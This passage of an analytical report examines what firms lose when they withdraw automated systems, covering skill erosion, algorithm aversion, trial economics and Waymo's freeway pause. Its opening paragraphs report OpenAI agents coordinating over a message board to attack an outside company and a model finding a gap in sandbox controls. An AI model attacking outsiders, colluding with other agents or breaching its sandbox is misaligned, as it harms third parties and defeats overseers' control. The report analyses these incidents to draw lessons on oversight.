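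The opposite view is that these failures are few compared with the enormous number of uses. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, the about 235,000 users in a sample Anthropic studied would alone use it for 4.7 million hours a week. Deployers also corrected some of these mistakes much faster than older ones. NEDA and Replit responded within days, whereas Boeing took about four years to replace its fuselage robots and Australia's government took more than four to end Robodebt's income averaging.

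But most of OpenAI's incidents happened in training or testing, so customers' hours are the wrong comparison. There must be far fewer training and test runs, and those runs involve stronger models and sometimes weaker safeguards. A count of known incidents also leaves out any that nobody noticed or disclosed.

A low failure rate per agent can also be misleading, because agents can influence each other. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking another company when acting alone, OpenAI could have expected about one attacker. Instead, about 700 joined in, because they could read each other's messages and build on each other's work. Tests of single agents would have given almost no warning of this.

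How quickly OpenAI corrected course depends on when one starts counting. It paused some work immediately after the Hugging Face attack, but that was about two months after its agents had begun using message boards. Its first set of changes then left a gap that another model found in September. This second failure suggests that the company was still discovering what its models could do by watching its controls fail. It doesn't prove that the first correction was careless, since no controls are perfect and OpenAI has never claimed that its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

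A repeated pattern is well supported for companies that test their most capable agents, and OpenAI's two pauses are the best evidence for it. It is much less well supported for ordinary use of coding agents, where most actions seem reversible and the known damage at Replit and AWS was limited. The evidence from ordinary use is also less complete, because most deployers don't have outside investigators reading their agents' transcripts.

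Incidents with little lasting harm can make an organization either more complacent or more careful. At NASA, safe landings helped make damaged seals seem normal, while OpenAI responded to its incidents by tightening its controls. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The attack was unusually hard to ignore because it had a victim outside the company and involved hundreds of agents. An agent that quietly exceeds its authority inside its deployer's own systems might not prompt the same response.

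## What is lost by the time a firm goes back, and how can the loss be limited?

A firm that takes work back from an automated system needs people who can do it. Some of them may have left while the system was running, and others may have forgotten how. The firm can limit this loss, but it has to start before it knows whether the system will last.

### Accountants who forgot how to do the work

The best-documented loss of this kind happened at a Finnish accounting firm known by the pseudonym AccComp. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues were interviewing its staff about automation in general when some accountants complained about a task that software used to do for them (*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, 2018).

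The task was managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which lose value over time. A Finnish company can write off that value at one rate in its accounts and another in its tax return, and somebody has to track the difference. If the company writes off €10,000 of a machine's value each year in its accounts and €20,000 in its tax return, the difference reaches €20,000 after two years.

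*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller study by the same group, reports that AccComp used the software for seven years, although their first paper says more than a decade. Managers dropped it in 2015 because they wanted a single accounting system, not because it made mistakes. The accountants didn't know everything the old software did, so when they listed the features they needed in the new system, they left some out. For two years, nobody recorded the differences between the two rates. The tax agency and clients began asking why the figures didn't match, and AccComp had to hire the old software's supplier to sort them out.

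The 2023 study, based on 25 interviews with 16 people, found that the accountants lost their skills because the software was so good. They stopped checking its reports. One of them copied its suggested answers into her replies to the tax agency, and another stopped paying attention during training because she knew the software would follow any new rules. AccComp had made one employee responsible for keeping the team's knowledge up to date, but that person left soon after managers decided to drop the software.

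To recover, the accountants worked out the old software's methods from its past records, studied the regulations and wrote their own manuals. Managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the team's skills were clearly improving.

The researchers never tested the accountants' skills, so they relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Only three interviewees in the first paper had used both systems, and one of them had never learned to do the task by hand. The missing entries are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. The old software had worked well, so its faults can't explain the trouble.

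AccComp kept its accountants, but a firm that automates to save labour usually stops replacing people who leave. If 15% of the staff leave each year, only 32% of those who once did the work by hand will still be there after seven years.

The automation may still have been worthwhile. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) writes that AccComp's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. Seven years of saved labour could easily outweigh two difficult years, but nobody has published the figures.

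### Capability debris

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the loss of human skill and judgment that remains after an organisation removes an AI system. Bad data is another of the six kinds of debris it describes. For example, if a system wrongly labels a customer as a fraud risk, the label may stay in the customer's file after the system is gone, and staff or a later system may act on it.

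Frimpong argues for capability debris more than he demonstrates it. He cites the first AccComp paper among his evidence that organisations struggle to regain lost skills, and neither of his own two cases measures skill. One case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and abandoned because it was biased against women. He acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgment afterwards.

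His other case, a Dutch system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits, is much better documented. A parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021 the government reported that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is good evidence that harm can outlast the system that caused it, but not that officials had forgotten how to assess a claim.

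Rohde (2026) makes a related argument about "capability debt" in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*: when AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that they need fewer people and hire fewer beginners, so years later the firm lacks experts. IBM gave a similar reason for hiring more entry-level staff. But Rohde combines other people's findings and does not measure the effect, which would take years to appear.

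The measured evidence comes mostly from one firm, but the general claim is still plausible because it agrees with Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they don't practise.

### Giving up on a system too soon

A firm can also lose by going back when it should have kept the system. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, on how people react to seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

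In the first experiment, participants used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw the true results. Others saw a statistical model's predictions and the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

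In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than people. But participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat a human. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Inflated expectations may be part of the reason, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). Suppose a firm's staff make errors on 6% of cases, and the firm buys a system that it expects to have an error rate of 1%. The actual rate is 4%. The manager sees four times as many errors as expected and withdraws the system, although it makes fewer errors than the staff. Excessive optimism led the firm both to buy the system and to reject it.

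Later studies suggest that people's general dislike of algorithms is weaker than the experiments might imply. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than one to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another analysis of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't call for a personal approach.

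These averages concern attitudes to AI in general, so they don't refute the narrower finding about what happens after people see an error. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public both rejected correct advice from an algorithm about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. This result doesn't refute the finding either, because the experiment didn't test whether an earlier mistake had made people less willing to take the algorithm's advice.

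It is also unclear how well the 2015 result applies to firms. Participants had to use either the model or their own judgment for all ten predictions that counted, whereas a firm can keep a system for some of its work. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting staff adjust a system's output may therefore prevent an unnecessary reversal, and gives them a reason to keep thinking about the work. But their adjustments can make a good forecast worse, so the firm should limit and record them.

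### The value of waiting

Suppose a firm has a new system and can cut staff now or run the system alongside them for a year. If it cuts staff now, it gains $10 million in the first year if the system works and loses $25 million if it fails. Running both costs $3 million and reveals which is true. If *p* is the chance that the system works, cutting now is better when

10*p* − 25(1 − *p*) > −3

which is true when *p* is above 22/35, or about 63%.

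A firm that believes the chance is 80% expects to gain $3 million by cutting now, so it cuts. If the true chance is 60%, the firm loses $4 million on average, $1 million more than it would lose by waiting. Overestimating the chance by only 20 percentage points is enough to change its decision.

The firm loses money in the first year by waiting, so it should wait only if it expects later gains to exceed that loss. If a working system would gain $10 million in each of the next two years, a trial is worth a $3 million loss as long as the chance of success is above 15%.

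The calculation assumes that the $25 million covers the full cost of a failure, including hiring and retraining, and that waiting doesn't let a rival get ahead. It treats a dollar lost as offsetting a dollar gained, although a small firm might not survive a $25 million loss. It also assumes that, after the first year, a working system is worth the same whichever option the firm chose.

A trial is also worth less if bad systems can pass it. Suppose one in five does, and the firm then cuts staff and loses the $25 million a year later. Cutting now becomes the better choice when the chance that the system works is above 57%, instead of 63%. A year's trial may reveal little about rare failures, which pilots often miss.

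A firm may do better than either of these by cutting most of the staff but keeping a few experienced people for the year. Suppose keeping them costs $1 million. If the system fails, they can train new staff, which reduces the other losses from $25 million to $12 million. The table shows the results for the first year, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | System works | System fails | Average at 60% | Average at 80% |
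|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff now | +10 | −25 | −4 | +3 |
| Run both for a year | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Cut most staff, keep a small team | +9 | −13 | +0.2 | +4.6 |

Keeping the small team is best whether the chance is 60% or 80%, so the firm's overconfidence no longer leads it to choose wrongly. The numbers are invented, and a small team would help less if the work needed hundreds of people at once. But anything that makes a reversal cheaper also reduces the cost of an inaccurate forecast. If going back cost only $5 million in total, as it might for a chatbot at a firm that still had its staff, switching to the new system would be better than waiting whenever the chance of success was above 13%.

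### Finding out while people can still do the work

One way to run both is to have staff do the work as usual while the system processes the same cases with its output hidden, and then compare the results. The system's mistakes then don't harm customers, and the staff stay in practice. But the results may not carry over to real use, as OpenAI found when it tested new models on old conversations and badly underestimated one kind of misbehaviour. A hidden test also can't show how people will respond to the system, so Taco Bell would not have learned from one that a customer might place an absurd order to get past the software.

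Once the system is in use, the firm can withhold it from a random share of cases. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 cases a month and sends 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to staff. Customers complain about 6% of the cases the system handles and 4% of those the staff handle. The standard error of that difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If using the system gains the firm $2.50 a case, the comparison costs $2,500 a month, and it gives staff 1,000 ordinary cases to practise on.

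METR's trial with software developers is the best evidence for withholding an AI system from randomly chosen cases, because its results contradicted the developers' own impression that AI had made them faster. A firm should start withholding the system early, because staff may later refuse to work without it, as some developers did in METR's second trial. The cases must also be chosen at random, because staff will look slow and expensive if managers give them only the cases that are hard for the system.

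Firms should measure the total time that people spend on each problem until it is solved, including checking, corrections and repeat calls, instead of counting the tickets or calls that a system closes. Call counts were a poor guide to the staff's workload at both HMRC and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. AccComp's experience suggests also testing whether anyone can still do the job by hand, for instance by asking an accountant to prepare one tax report each quarter without the software.

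A firm can limit the cost of mistakes by widening a system's authority in steps. Suppose 2% of the refunds an agent grants are mistakes. With a limit of $50 per refund, the mistakes in 1,000 refunds would cost at most $1,000, compared with $100,000 if the limit were $5,000. But each step has to include the kinds of cases the firm wants to learn about. The firm won't learn much from $50 refunds about fraudsters who bother only with large ones.

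A firm should also decide in advance what result will make it withdraw the system. Suppose it would accept an error rate of 2% but not 4%, and will withdraw the system if staff find 30 or more errors in 1,000 cases. If errors are independent, it will wrongly withdraw a system with a 2% error rate about 2% of the time, and correctly withdraw one with a 4% error rate about 96% of the time. The rule helps keep a manager from withdrawing a good system just after seeing an embarrassing mistake. It also makes blaming a bad system's results on something else harder than it was for GM's managers.

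That rule suits frequent errors of similar severity. A single severe error may be reason enough to stop, and the firm should list such errors beforehand. OpenAI's rule for pausing its agents after an alarm follows this principle. The evidence for setting such limits in advance is mostly indirect, because it comes from firms that waited too long without them and might have ignored a limit even if they had set one.

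### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, narrowed its service in November 2026 without abandoning it. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

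The regulator added a restriction to Waymo's permit instead of revoking it, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides outside California too, which the order didn't require. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It kept providing more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep learning about the problem.

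Anderson (2026) describes in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* how Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo withdrew the cars from whole freeways, which makes sense because a rule against entering construction zones works only if the car recognises them, and the cars had trouble doing that. A car can easily tell from a map whether a road is a freeway. The restriction doesn't remove the danger, since ordinary streets have construction zones too, but cars usually enter those more slowly.

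This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, it stopped freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the cars entered construction zones again. A gradual return limits how many cars can make a mistake, but it doesn't prove that a fix works, especially if the cars seldom encounter the situation that caused the incidents. This time, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to such hazards before California lifts the restriction. That is a better condition than a fixed number of weeks without an incident.

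### What caution costs

Keeping driverless cars off the road could lead to more crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At those rates, people would have almost three more crashes for every million miles they drove themselves instead of taking a Waymo.

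Waymo's safety benefit varies by place. Its crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The benefit may also be different on freeways, where Waymo began offering rides in California only in November 2025. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's past record is also hard to interpret because its software constantly changes. So the freeway pause may have been right even if a ban on all of Waymo's driving would have made the roads more dangerous.

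Waiting costs money for the firms whose systems would have worked. Suppose ten firms can either cut staff now or keep them alongside the AI system for a year, and six of the systems work. If all ten wait, those six firms each end the year $13 million worse off than if they had cut staff immediately, a total of $78 million. The other four each avoid $22 million in losses, a total of $88 million. Waiting is better by $10 million overall, even though it leaves most of the firms worse off. If seven of the systems work, waiting costs the group $25 million more than it saves.

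Preserving skills costs money too, and some skills aren't worth preserving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that keeping up obsolete skills takes time people could spend learning useful ones. AccComp's accounting manager valued the knowledge his team had regained, but he also said profit margins were so thin that automation was "the way to go". A firm that would always replace a broken system with another system rather than with people gains little by paying staff to practise the old method. Its staff may still need to understand the work well enough to check it, as accountants do when they are legally responsible for a tax report that software has prepared.
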